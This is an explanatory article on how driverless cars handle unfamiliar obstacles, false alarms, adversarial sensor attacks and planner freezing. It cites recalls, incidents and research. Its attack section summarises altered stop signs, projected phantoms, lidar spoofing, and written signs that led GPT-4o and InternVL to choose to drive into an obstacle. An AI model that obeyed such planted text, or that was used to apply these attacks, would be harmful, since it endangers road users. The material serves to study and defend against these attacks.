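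Sinha and colleagues also tested their monitors on road scenes in CARLA, a driving simulator. A simulated car drove along set routes, both with and without objects that could trick it into an unsafe decision, such as the truck with the traffic lights. The monitors had to tell the two kinds of scene apart:

| Monitor | Input | Dangerous scenes caught | False alarms on normal scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
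| Mahalanobis distance | Features from the car's object detector | 40% | 13% |
| GPT-4V, reasoning step by step | Camera image | 89% | 10% |
| Similarity of CLIP embeddings | Camera image | 86% | 5% |
| The same, with stored scenes only from routes that had no planted objects | Camera image | 99% | 57% |
| Similarity of Mistral embeddings | Correct list of the objects present | 95% | 5% |

CLIP is a model trained on images and their captions, and Mistral is a medium-sized language model. Mistral had the best balance, but it was given a perfect list of objects, which no real car has. The detector meant to supply that list sometimes described genuine stop signs in the simulator as images of stop signs.

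The jump from 5 to 57 percent is the most important result for a robotaxi operator. In the main test, some of CLIP's stored scenes came from the same routes without the planted objects, so a planted object was almost the only new thing in a dangerous scene. When the routes were new as well, CLIP flagged small differences in scenery. A monitor tuned in Phoenix could do the same when first used in Denver. Monitors that compare lists of objects are less sensitive to scenery, because the lists leave out details such as the color of houses.

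In a separate test, Sinha and colleagues described road scenes only in text, with oddities such as a blank speed limit sign. Adding new kinds of normal objects to the stored scenes improved detection more than adding more scenes of the same kind. A monitor may therefore benefit more from a few thousand miles on different streets than from a million more on familiar ones.

All these percentages depend on which unfamiliar scenes the researchers chose. The CARLA test shows how the methods compare on one set of scenes, but a car will meet others on city streets. Hodge and colleagues make the same criticism of detection research in general and call for better benchmarks for safety-critical systems.

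### Obstacles without names

With the geometric approach, a car can avoid a sofa without being trained to recognize one. Software estimates the ground surface from the lidar points and divides the space above it into small boxes. It marks a box as occupied if enough echoes come from it, and the planner keeps the car out of occupied boxes. This is probably the best protection against unfamiliar objects that are large and solid, and it works even when the classifier mislabels the object with high confidence.

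It works less well for things that are thin or flat. Suppose that a lidar's scan lines are 0.2 degrees apart:

spacing at 40 meters = 40 m × tan(0.2°) ≈ 14 cm

Most of a chain 2 centimeters thick can hang between two of these lines. The few echoes that come back from it look much like the stray echoes from rain or dust, which the software has to discard. At 10 meters the lines are only 3.5 centimeters apart and the chain is easier to detect, but a car going 30 miles an hour can no longer stop in time.

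A similar problem occurred in San Francisco on March 21, 2023, when a windstorm brought down overhead lines of Muni, the city's transit system, near Leavenworth and Clay Streets. Two driverless Cruise cars went through the yellow caution tape and into the wires, according to ABC7 News. The wires caught on the cars' rooftop equipment, and the cars kept going until the tension stopped them.

In a fire department report obtained by the San Francisco news site Mission Local, a firefighter complained that the car had failed to recognize the tape, the warning boards and the thick wire hanging in its path. The car also "did not recognize when it hit the heavy wire", or that it was dragging the wire on its roof for half a block. The wire carried no electricity at the time.

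The Drive's *Cruise autonomous robotaxis rear ends bus get tangled in power lines* points out that Cruise equipped the cars with lidar as well as cameras and radar, so they had plenty of sensors. Cruise said only that some of its cars had "briefly entered areas with downed trees or power lines", and did not explain why. The software may have ignored the fallen wires because they were like the Muni wires above many San Francisco streets, only a few meters lower. A car has to ignore those overhead wires to avoid braking constantly.

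Tandon and colleagues classify driving into downed wires as a perception failure, and the firefighter's report supports this. But the cars could have noticed the problem in another way. Hodge and colleagues describe monitors that predict how a machine's state should change after each action and compare the prediction with what happens:

surprise = ‖actual next state − predicted next state‖

A car dragging a cable should accelerate less than it normally would at the same motor power. A monitor that checks for this difference can't prevent the first contact, but it might have stopped the car within a few meters instead of half a block.

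Wet concrete is difficult for the geometric approach because it is roughly as flat as a road, so nothing sticks up for the lidar to measure. A camera might pick up its sheen, but rain makes ordinary roads shiny too. In August 2023, a Cruise car drove into a section of Golden Gate Avenue that city workers were paving, and its front wheels sank in. The car had no passengers, according to Business Insider's *A driverless car in San Francisco drove right into wet concrete* (2023).

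Workers had also closed off the section of wet concrete with cones and stood with flags at both ends, according to Autoblog's *Autonomous Cruise taxi drives through road construction site into freshly poured concrete* (2023). Any robotaxi is trained on cones and flag workers, so the car probably passed familiar warnings before it reached the unfamiliar concrete. Cruise confirmed that the car had entered a construction area and stopped in wet concrete, but offered no explanation. The city had Cruise repave the section at the company's expense.

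Eight days before the car sank, city officials had called for "better perception of caution tape, cones & wires" in *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (City and County of San Francisco, 2023), a presentation to state regulators. These are mostly thin or small objects whose meaning matters more than their size. Caution tape would not damage a car, so a system that relied only on geometry might reasonably drive through it. To stop, the car has to recognize the tape as a warning.

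### The price of false alarms

It would be easy to catch more of these hazards by setting every threshold lower, but the car would then stop for harmless things too. A robotaxi checks its surroundings so often that even a very small error rate adds up. Take a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, and assume an average speed of 20 miles an hour and 10 checks a second:

4,000,000 miles ÷ 20 miles an hour = 200,000 hours = 720 million seconds

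720 million seconds × 10 checks a second = 7.2 billion checks

At one false alarm per million checks, a fleet making 7.2 billion checks a week would have 7,200 false alarms. NHTSA's *Investigation PE25013* put Waymo at about 2 million miles a week in October 2025, which would mean 3,600. At the 5 percent false-alarm rate in the CARLA test, the larger fleet would have 360 million a week, an average of one every two seconds in every moving car. A monitor with that rate could trigger a closer look at a scene, but it could not be allowed to operate the brakes.

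Whether 7,200 alarms a week is too many depends on what each one does. If a remote worker needed half a minute to dismiss each alarm, they would take 60 hours a week, about one and a half full-time jobs. If each alarm made the car brake hard, each one could cause a rear-end collision like the one in Chandler in 2020, when a driver hit a Waymo that had stopped for no visible reason.

Most alarms would also be false. Suppose that a dangerous unfamiliar object turns up once every 10,000 miles, or 400 times a week, and that the monitor catches 95 percent of them. Each week there would be 380 real alarms and 7,200 false ones, or about 19 false alarms for every real one. Someone who reviews alarms all day will get used to dismissing them.

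The simplest remedy is to respond only if the alarm persists, but false alarms often do, because a shadow that looks like a pit in one image usually looks like a pit a tenth of a second later. If errors in successive checks were independent, two false alarms in a row would occur only once in a trillion pairs of checks, or about once every two and a half years for the whole fleet.

Suppose instead that each of the 7,200 false alarms starts a separate episode, and that it has a 50 percent chance of surviving each further check. Requiring five alarms in a row would leave:

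7,200 × 0.5⁴ = 450 a week

If the chance of surviving is 90 percent, about 4,700 remain. Requiring detections to persist therefore works well against brief false detections but poorly against lasting ones, so operators have to measure which kind their cars produce.

Running five checks instead of one takes an extra 0.4 seconds. In that time, a car travels about 5 meters at 30 miles an hour and almost 12 meters at a highway speed of 65. In the delivery van example, a car that took one second to react stopped about 4 meters short of the van. With the extra delay, it would still be moving at about 7 miles an hour when it reached the van.

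Operators can also require two sensors to agree that there is a hazard. If the camera and the lidar each raise a false alarm once in a thousand checks, and their errors are independent, both will raise one on the same check only once in a million. But if each catches 90 percent of real hazards, they will both catch the same hazard only 81 percent of the time. The missed hazards would mostly be the kinds of objects discussed in this section, such as a chain, which the lidar barely registers and the camera may miss at night.

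Requiring the sensors to agree also delays the car's response, because it has to wait for the slower sensor. If the camera detects an object 100 meters away but the lidar does not get enough echoes from it until 60 meters, a car traveling at 30 miles an hour waits three seconds for confirmation. It can still stop comfortably in the remaining 60 meters, but a car traveling at 65 miles an hour cannot, because firm braking from that speed takes more than 100 meters.

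A graded response avoids part of this dilemma. The car can ease off as soon as one sensor raises an alarm, and brake harder if the alarm persists or a second sensor confirms it. A false alarm then slows the car only slightly, which passengers may not notice. AESOP's drone similarly slows down to keep its escape routes open.

### Seen but undervalued

Another way to avoid needless stops is to estimate how much harm hitting each object would do. A car can drive through a plastic bag or a pile of leaves, and stopping for either would be a nuisance. Waymo's software gives objects a "damage score", presumably for this purpose, and a mistaken score led to a recall.

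On May 21, 2024, a Waymo without passengers hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in an alley in Phoenix. Nobody was hurt, but the car had some damage. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which covers 672 vehicles, such a collision could happen if four things were true at once. The pole stood within the road's boundaries, with no hard road edge on the car's map to separate it from the drivable surface. The perception system had given the pole a low damage score. The pole was in the car's intended path, and there was nothing else nearby that the car would have avoided.

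So the car had detected the pole, since software can't score an object it hasn't detected, but it had underestimated how bad it would be to hit it. An alarm for unfamiliar objects probably wouldn't have helped, because utility poles are among the most common objects on American streets. The condition about nearby objects suggests that cars may have avoided some poles only because they were steering around a trash can or a parked car beside the pole.

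Waymo updated its software to respond better to poles and added a hard road edge to its map between poles and the drivable surface. Every car had both changes by June 6, just over two weeks after the crash. The map protects cars only from poles that were there when Waymo last updated it, so the software still has to deal with poles that have been put up or knocked over since then.

The recall over gates and chains came in May 2025 and covered 1,212 vehicles. It involved at least 16 collisions between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which caused injuries. NHTSA had asked about seven of them, and Waymo told the agency about nine more. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes the collisions to either how the cars detected the barrier or how they responded to it, which together cover almost every step from sensing to braking. The filing does not break down the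 collisions by cause, and it leaves the field for the cause of the defect blank.

The chains may have been hard to detect because they are thin, but that hardly explains the collisions with gates. NHTSA wrote in a letter to Waymo, *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024), that several collisions involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid". If a gate was open when the company mapped the street, the map may show a clear way through. NHTSA asked how Waymo handled traffic control devices that someone moves after the mapping, and objects that normally stand still but are moving, for example on a trailer. It also asked about false alarms, such as a response to something that only looks like a traffic control device.

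Waymo says it had already found the problem and was working on updates when NHTSA began its investigation. It released the key update on November 7, 2024, and had installed it on every car by December 26. According to Waymo, the update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions, but the filing doesn't include collision rates from before or after it. The last collision in the filing happened on December 11, during the rollout, and the filing doesn't specify which software version that car was running.

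NHTSA closed its investigation in July 2025, citing both recalls and its analysis of the data, according to The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025). Less than a year later, Waymo filed a recall for another hazard that its cars could detect but did not respond to strongly enough. On faster roads, they might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

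## Withstanding objects made to deceive the sensors

Driverless cars have hit poles, chains and fallen wires that nobody put there to deceive them. But someone who wants to cause such a mistake can search for an object or marking that does, as researchers have for about ten years. Their attacks make a car stop for something that isn't there or keep it from stopping for something real. Most of the tests used research software or the driver-assistance systems of ordinary cars, not robotaxis.

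### How a small change flips the answer

A neural network computes its scores from a great many numbers, so tiny changes can add up. Suppose that a classifier receives a photo of a stop sign as 150,000 brightness values between 0 and 1, and that "stop sign" leads "speed limit sign" by 10 points. Changing one value by 0.01 moves the lead by only 0.0001 points, up or down depending on the pixel. Random changes of this size mostly cancel out and typically move the lead by about 0.04 points. An attacker who knows the right direction for every pixel can make them all push the same way:

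shift = 150,000 × 0.0001 = 15 points

"Speed limit sign" now leads by 5 points, although a person would hardly notice the change in the photo. The same thing happens in real networks, even though the effect of one pixel there depends on the others.

The attacker needs access to the network to know the directions. Robotaxi companies keep their networks secret, so an outsider would have to develop the attack on a similar network, called a *surrogate*, and hope for *transfer*, meaning that the attack also works on the real network.

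The attacker in this example also edits the image directly. On a street, an attacker can usually change only the object, not how the camera records it. A stop sign 75 centimeters wide spans about 1 degree of the camera's view at 40 meters and about 4 degrees at 10 meters, where it covers 16 times as many pixels. An altered sign has to work at both sizes, at an angle, in sun and shade, and in dozens of images in a row. If the car also has lidar, radar or a map that lists the sign, the attacker may have to deal with those too.

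### Stop signs that a car overlooks

In the best-known physical attack, described in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), researchers put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. A classifier misread the sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8 percent of video frames from a moving car. A classifier only names the sign it is given, but a car needs a detector, which must also find the sign in a view of the whole street. Another group soon replied with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) traces the dispute back to an earlier demonstration in 2016 and a rebuttal in 2017.

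Later attacks did fool detectors, but a car can miss a sign in many frames and still stop for it. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) measured how these misses affect driving. They printed altered stop signs from earlier research, filmed them from 45 meters down to 4, and recorded how often each detector found the sign at each distance. They then fed these detection rates into a simulated car with a tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo software and standard controls.

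The five attacks the researchers tested hid the stop sign about 45 percent of the time on average, but none made the simulated car cross the stop line at 25, 30 or 35 miles an hour, in ten runs at each speed. The attacks worked best at long range, where hiding the sign mattered least. At 30 miles an hour the car needed about 15 meters to brake, and at 15 to 20 meters a detector still found one of the altered signs in 90 percent of frames. By then the tracker had registered the sign. The researchers then designed an attack that took the braking distance into account, and the violation rate rose by around 70 percentage points. The older attacks therefore failed partly because they were poorly designed, and it would be a mistake to rely on other attacks failing too.

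Commercial systems are harder to attack because their software is secret. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first success against a sign reader in a production car. Wang, Xie and colleagues ran a broader test for *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024). They borrowed or rented four recent models from popular brands and drove them at 5 miles an hour across a rooftop parking lot, past altered stop and 25-mile-an-hour speed limit signs. They tested 30 combinations of attack, surrogate network, sign and car, three times each.

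In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car read the sign correctly every time. The attacks succeeded 6.67 percent of the time overall, compared with an average of 51.6 percent in the papers that introduced them. The other two combinations both hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs. One used an attack that had transferred only 18.9 percent of the time in its original paper, so results on research software can also underestimate the danger to a particular product.

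The researchers found a possible reason for the failures. Three of the four cars remembered a sign's position until they had driven past it. When the researchers showed one of these cars a sign for one second and then hid it for a minute, the car still responded at the right place. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. An attack that creates a false sign has to succeed only once. If each of five independent moments gives either attack a 50 percent chance:

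hiding a real sign: 0.5⁵ ≈ 3%

creating a false sign: 1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97%

Memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because the only car without it was never fooled and the car that was fooled twice had it. Poor transfer from the surrogate networks probably explains much of the rest.

### Signs and people that aren't there

False signs have fooled real cars, including robotaxis. In 2024, Jason Carr of Arizona stood near the edge of a road in a T-shirt with a picture of a stop sign. Waymo robotaxis stopped, and drove on when Carr walked away or covered the picture, according to CarExpert. Commenters objected that the cars might have stopped for a pedestrian close to the road. Carr repeated the test from the sidewalk, and three of four cars stopped. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024) notes that no harm resulted.

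Four cars are a small sample, and a comparison with a plain T-shirt would have helped. The T-shirt also showed an ordinary stop sign in an unusual place, so making it required no search for a weakness in the network. Crossing guards and road crews hold up real stop signs, so it is reasonable for a car to respond to one even when it is next to a person's chest.

Projected or displayed images can also deceive a car. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020), in *Phantom of the ADAS*, projected an image of a pedestrian onto a road, and a Tesla on Autopilot braked for it. They also inserted a stop sign into an advertisement on a digital billboard for a fraction of a second, and the Tesla stopped in the middle of the road. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021), which summarizes a Wired article, 0.42 seconds was enough to deceive the Tesla and 0.125 seconds was enough for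 a Mobileye driver-assistance device. However, Nassi's project page gives 0.125 seconds for the Tesla.

The Tesla also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which would not have detected a projection. Nassi and colleagues suspect that it follows a "better safe than sorry" policy, braking even if only the camera detects an obstacle. Researchers at Cruise and elsewhere answered that more highly automated cars use several sensors, including lidar, which this attack doesn't affect. Whether such a car brakes still depends on how its software resolves the disagreement between camera and lidar.

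Advertisements may have the same effect by accident. DM News' *Driverless Car Slams Brakes After Mistaking Bus Advert for Pedestrians*, citing The Telegraph, reports that a driverless car made an emergency stop because of life-size pictures of actors on the side of a bus.

The viewing angle limits some of these tricks. *PHANTOM* (2025) used anamorphic images, which look distorted from most positions but realistic from one. In the CARLA driving simulator, they became fully effective only when the car was 6 to 8 meters away. At 30 miles an hour, a car covers 8 meters in about 0.6 seconds, which is enough time to brake suddenly but not to come to a full stop.

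### False shapes in lidar data

Lidar measures shapes directly, but the neural networks that often interpret its measurements can also be deceived. In *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020) designed a rooftop object meant to hide the car carrying it. They did not build the object, but calculated the laser echoes it would produce and added them to recorded street scans. In these altered scans, it hid cars from one type of detector about 80 percent of the time.

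The object's success depended on the detector. A version that hid cars from one detector 77 percent of the time succeeded only 8 percent of the time against a detector that organizes the points differently. The researchers also counted a car as hidden if the detector drew its outline too inaccurately, so some of the "invisible" cars may have been detected but misplaced. The car's own echoes were all still present, so a planner that avoids every occupied space would probably still have avoided the car.

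*Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) tested a 3D-printed adversarial object. Baidu Apollo's lidar software missed it in all 36 frames recorded from a moving car, but detected a plain box in 12 of 18 frames. Apollo is open to researchers, but the 2019 result is weak evidence of how the software in Baidu's robotaxis performs today.

Other attackers interfere with the laser light instead of altering the object. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues aimed a laser device from the roadside at a car traveling at up to 60 kilometers an hour (37 miles an hour). False echoes overwrote the real ones from a pedestrian. At the highest speed, detection software missed the pedestrian at least 96 percent of the time until the car was 20 meters away, about the distance it needs to brake, not counting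 reaction time.

In a second experiment, a vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system, hit an inflatable mock car at 5 kilometers an hour after the attack removed the car from its lidar data. At 15 kilometers an hour, the vehicle stopped in front of a wall that existed only in the data and stayed there throughout the attack. The false wall worked on an older lidar with a predictable scanning pattern. Newer models vary their timing, which defeats this attack, and some mark their own pulses so they can reject others. An adapted version of the removal attack still got past the marking.

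These experiments are more realistic than earlier ones, which reached at most 5 kilometers an hour, but the fast car was not driving itself and the self-driving car was slow. The equipment was also expensive, and *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) notes that such attacks need precise aim, exact timing and constant contact with a moving sensor. Mirrors are much cheaper. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used them to make objects appear or disappear in lidar data, and disrupted Autoware in simulated drives.

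### End-to-end systems and written signs

An attack on an end-to-end system only needs to make it choose a bad path, whether or not it misidentifies a particular object. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) tested two such systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, on a 1,130-meter route in the CARLA simulator. They simulated blurring, electrical interference and ghost objects in the camera images, and left the lidar and the other sensors untouched. The driving score fell by up to 99 percent. Even occasional disturbances to the images caused severe failures.

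The score doesn't show whether a car stopped or crashed:

driving score = percentage of route completed × penalty factors for violations

Hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.5, and running a red light multiplies it by 0.7. A car that does both but finishes the route scores 35, the same as a car that drives perfectly but freezes 35 percent of the way through. A 99 percent drop in the score could therefore come from unsafe driving or from freezing.

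Some newer driving systems include a vision-language model, which describes a scene and reasons about it in words. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) warns that invisible changes to the images these systems receive could cause sudden acceleration and wrong steering. But if the model can read, an attacker may not need to make the change invisible. In *CHAI* (2025), Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues used written signs that anyone could see.

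Researchers placed an obstacle in front of a small robot car and asked AI models whether the car should proceed. Without a sign, GPT-4o wrongly chose to proceed 4 percent of the time. This rose to 88 percent with a printed sign on the obstacle and 93 percent with a sign beside it. For InternVL, an open model, the corresponding rates were 17, 54 and 42 percent. In one case GPT-4o's answer included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, but it still chose to proceed because the sign suggested that it was safe. The rates come from the models' answers to photos from the robot's camera, so they don't measure how often the car crashed.

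Not every command on a sign fools a model. GPT-4o correctly ignored some simple signs when pedestrians were crossing, and the researchers had to search for wording and designs that worked. Newer models reason better, but they also read text better, and Burbano and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o's skill at reading text made it easier to fool than InternVL on new scenes.

A model that ignored all writing would miss a flag worker's sign at a road closure, so it has to distinguish real traffic signs from other text. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) shows a model failing to do this in edited street photos. Told to drive ahead, the model instead followed text on a billboard and turned right. In another scene, it drove past a real "Road Closed" sign.

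*Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026) found that short, false spoken alerts, such as a shout to watch out, could also halt robots controlled by language models. A filter that removes these words would remove genuine warnings too. Other defenses often prevented the hard stop but still left the robot interrupted, for example because it kept acknowledging the alert and waiting.

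| Attack | Likely effect on a car | Where researchers or others have shown it |
|---|---|---|
| Altered stop sign | Fails to stop | Research software and production cars |
| Picture of a stop sign | Stops | Production cars and, informally, Waymo robotaxis |
| Projected pedestrian | Stops | A production Tesla |
| Object that hides itself or the car carrying it | Fails to stop | Research software |
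| False lidar echoes | Either | A test vehicle running Autoware |
| Mirrors | Either | Autoware and a simulator |
| Disturbed camera images | Either | End-to-end research systems in a simulator |
| Written command | Either | A small robot car and edited photos |

### Defenses and what they cost

Designers who combine sensors have to decide what the car does when they disagree. Suppose that an attacker can fool the camera 60 percent of the time and the lidar 20 percent, independently, whether to hide an obstacle or to create one. If the car brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle:

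hiding an obstacle: 0.6 × 0.2 = 12%

creating a false one: 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 68%

If the car brakes only when both sensors report an object, it makes fewer needless stops but misses more real obstacles. Braking on either report is the better rule at short range, because a needless stop usually does less harm than a collision, but it lets an attacker stop the car by fooling just one sensor. An object designed to fool both would also break the assumption that their errors are independent. *SoK* (2025), a review of how sensor attacks affect the car's behavior, finds that false lidar echoes lead to a collision only under certain conditions, including that the system gives lidar priority over its other sensors. More sensors also cost more, and each can be attacked. Sato and colleagues therefore consider combining sensors useful but far from sufficient.

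A map that lists every stop sign is a strong defense against stickers, because the car knows where to stop even if it can't recognize the sign. But the map can't include signs held by crossing guards or road workers. A car that ignored every sign missing from its map wouldn't stop for Carr's T-shirt, but it would also drive past a road worker holding up a stop sign. The Waymos' response to the shirt suggests that they don't ignore unmapped signs.

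Tracking an object over time protects against attacks that work only in some frames. But it can also let a false detection persist, as happens in cars that remember signs.

In *adversarial training*, engineers add deceptive examples to the training data. Tu and colleagues tried a simplified version, because the full method needs a great deal of computation. They then designed a new rooftop object to attack the retrained detector, and it deceived the detector 11 percent of the time, down from 77 percent before retraining. Training on cars with random shapes on their roofs lowered the rate to 14 percent. Accuracy on normal scenes barely changed with either method. However, the training protects only against the kind of object it used, and an 11 percent failure rate is still high when each failure is a missed car.

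Plausibility checks look for details that don't fit. Nassi and colleagues trained four small networks to judge a detected object's lighting, context, surface and depth. Together, the networks recognized 99.4 percent of phantoms with no false alarms in the test, though some would probably still occur over a fleet's billions of checks. Sahu and colleagues compare overlapping camera views and successive images, but they trained their detector on the same three attacks it has to recognize, so it might miss a different one.

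Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026), in *D-SLAMSpoof*, looked for conflicts between lidar data and the car's own motion sensors to detect false echoes that make a car mistake its position. Cars usually have motion sensors already, so the check needs no new hardware. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks*, compared scans from neighboring cars instead, since a laser attack can typically reach only one car at a time. This worked in simulation. On a real street it would require other equipped cars nearby, a fast data link and some way to know that their data is genuine.

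Detecting an attack doesn't restore the missing information. Jamming is easy to notice because it fills a lidar scan with random points, but *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) notes that these points contain almost nothing from which to recover the real scene, so it tries to rebuild the scene from the sensor's rawer signal. Otherwise the car has to slow down or stop, which prevents a crash but still lets an attacker who only wanted to block the street succeed.

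### Whether these attacks matter

People who want to stop a robotaxi don't need to deceive its sensors, since a traffic cone will do. They may not even have to go near the car. Hong (2026), in *A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos ordered*, reports on a prank that sent 50 robotaxis to the same street without deceiving any sensors. Someone who wants to hurt people also has simpler weapons than an aimed laser. These simpler methods, and the 28 failures in 30 combinations on production cars, are good reasons to spend money on ordinary obstacles first.

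But a cone can't make a car run over a pedestrian, whereas an attack that hides the pedestrian from the car's sensors might. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of attacks on lidar, therefore considers hidden objects far more dangerous than false ones. Cars in a fleet also share software, so an object that deceives one may deceive thousands, while a trick that fools one human driver may not fool the next. Nassi and colleagues point out that a projection leaves nothing at the scene, so investigators could mistake its effects for an ordinary perception failure. Sato and colleagues add that an attacker might use a laser instead of a rock to discredit the technology itself.

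The cone argument is therefore convincing for stoppages but weak for collisions. The risk of collisions depends on whether the attacks work on robotaxis, which the published experiments don't settle. Robotaxis have more sensors and better maps than the production cars that resisted most of the altered signs, but they have no driver to notice a mistake. Sato and colleagues warned several companies before publishing, and acknowledge that Waymo and others may have their own defenses.

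The research is useful even without attackers, because some of the same weaknesses cause accidental errors. People sometimes drive with couches or canoes on their roofs. When Tu and colleagues put an unaltered couch on the roofs of cars in their scans, the detector missed 23 percent of the cars it had found before. With a canoe, it missed 27 percent.

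## Deciding whether to wait, go around or drive on

A driverless car's planner, the software that chooses whether to wait, go around or drive on, can make the wrong choice even when the car has detected everything around it correctly. It can wait when the way is open or drive on when it should stop. In one simulation, a car stood for half an hour in front of an open lane because of two cardboard boxes beside the road. In San Antonio in April 2026, a Waymo detected floodwater on the road ahead and slowed down but kept going.

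### How a planner chooses

Planners typically have three layers, as Wan, Shen and colleagues explain in *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022). Route planning picks the streets. Behavioral planning makes decisions such as following the lane, changing lanes or stopping. Local planning then works out the exact path and speed.

Suppose the car from the delivery van example has stopped behind the van, and the person who stepped out has taken a parcel indoors. The car could squeeze past within its lane, cross the center line to go around, or wait.

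The car first rules out any option that would break a hard rule. If it must stay at least 50 centimeters from any vehicle, it can't squeeze past one with only 20 to spare. It may also have to wait a few seconds before going around if a rule forbids entering the oncoming lane when another car is close.

The planner then ranks the remaining options by cost. With invented figures, let each second of expected delay cost 1 point, and suppose that the van will stay for another 40 seconds. Going around would take 3 seconds. The developers also charge 10 points for the risk of driving in the oncoming lane, 20 for crossing a solid line and 2 for the swerve:

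waiting: 40 points

going around: 3 + 10 + 20 + 2 = 35 points

A driverless car goes around a parked van, but would stay behind one waiting for a red light that will change in 15 seconds. Its choice therefore depends largely on whether the planner classifies the vehicle ahead as parked or as part of a queue. Human drivers look for clues such as hazard lights, an open rear door or an empty driver's seat.

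If the developers had instead made the solid line a hard rule, the car would wait until the van left, however long that took. Hard rules are predictable, but each one adds situations in which the car has no way forward. Penalties are more flexible, but a large enough penalty for the alternative can outweigh any of them, and the car may then cross a line it should never cross.

If every way forward would break a hard rule, the car waits and checks again a fraction of a second later. Waiting is almost always possible, so developers may be tempted to treat it as having no downside.

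An end-to-end network learns these trade-offs from examples of driving, so an engineer can't look up the penalty for crossing a line. Wan and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the industry's planning software still generally used programmed logic, partly because it is easier to debug and to combine with safety rules.

### The freezing robot problem

Researchers who build robots for crowded places call this endless waiting the *freezing robot problem*. *L2B* (2020) explains that when a place is crowded enough, the planner rates every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stays where it is or takes long detours. *Frozone* (2020) adds that a frozen robot may also oscillate indefinitely. On a street, that could look like a car that repeatedly creeps forward and stops.

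Cautious predictions are one cause. A pedestrian walks at about 1.4 meters per second and can turn at any moment, so the area the person might reach grows quickly:

reach after 3 seconds = 1.4 m/s × 3 s = 4.2 m

Two people standing on opposite curbs of a street 7 meters wide could together reach every part of it within three seconds. A planner that avoids any space a person might reach would therefore not drive between them, although human drivers routinely pass people on sidewalks. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) calls this problem an "uncertainty explosion".

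Better prediction helps, but even a robot with perfect predictions of where everyone will walk could freeze. People at a busy crosswalk make room when a car edges forward. A planner that treats their paths as fixed can't account for the gap this creates. The planner needs a model of how people react to the car, or a way to ask them to move. The robot in *L2B* can address the people in front of it to clear a path.

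Relying on people to move aside is risky. *EvoPlan* (2026) tested a simulated robot among up to 50 pedestrians in a factory. With 10 pedestrians, the robot kept about a meter away from everyone and hit nobody. At roughly twice that density, no path stayed outside the 1.2-meter personal zone around each person, so the robot accepted smaller gaps to keep moving. With 50 pedestrians, it averaged about 2.5 collisions per run. A small robot might cause no injury in some of those collisions, but a two-ton car should stop rather than accept smaller gaps.

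### Stopped by things beside the road

Crowds are a hard case, but planners have also frozen on empty roads. Ziwen Wan and colleagues made the first systematic search for such stops, testing two planners from versions of Baidu's Apollo and one from Autoware.

They first had to define a needless stop. They described situations in which ordinary driving norms leave little doubt that the car should proceed, such as when it is following its lane and every object is stationary and outside the lane. If a planner stopped the car in such a situation, they counted it as a flaw.

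The researchers recorded 40 simulated drives, five in each of eight scenarios such as following a lane, changing lanes or passing an intersection. These drives gave them 28,789 starting points. For each one, a program added boxes, parked bicycles, pedestrians or vehicles in places where they should not have mattered. It kept the arrangements that brought the planner closest to stopping, altered them slightly and tried again.

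The program measured how close the planner was to stopping the car by using the comparisons in the planner's code. If the code stops the car when the free width falls below 2.11 meters, an arrangement of objects that leaves 2.2 meters is closer to a stop than one that leaves 2.6. The planner received the exact position and size of every object, so perception errors could not have caused the stops.

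The search found nine flaws, with at least one in every planner. Seven could stop the car permanently, one could keep it from ever changing lanes, and one could make it brake hard. The search took an average of 46 seconds to find a flaw. A general-purpose testing tool found none of them in 24 hours, so a developer could easily miss them.

One flaw was in the rule that decides whether a lane is blocked. Apollo measured the space between the objects on either side and subtracted a safety buffer of 40 centimeters for each. If the rest was narrower than the car, which is 2.11 meters wide, the lane counted as blocked. With a box just outside each edge of a narrow city lane, 2.7 meters wide, the result is:

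free width = 2.7 m − 2 × 0.4 m = 1.9 m

Apollo treated the lane as blocked, although the car would have fit with about 30 centimeters to spare on each side. On a single-lane road, the car waits there permanently.

Autoware used an even larger buffer of 1.2 meters. In a simulation, it stopped about 10 meters short of two boxes beside the road and was still there after 30 minutes. The researchers read the code and confirmed that it would never have moved. They also drove a real car by hand down a marked lane in a parking lot, past a cardboard box and a trash can, then ran Autoware on the recorded sensor data. Autoware detected both objects correctly and decided to stop in every frame.

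Another flaw affected intersections with stop signs. Apollo lists the vehicles and bicycles that arrived before it and waits for each of them to leave. It counted any within 5 meters of the center of a lane as waiting their turn, which was wide enough to include bicycles parked off the road. The car then kept waiting for those bicycles at an empty intersection.

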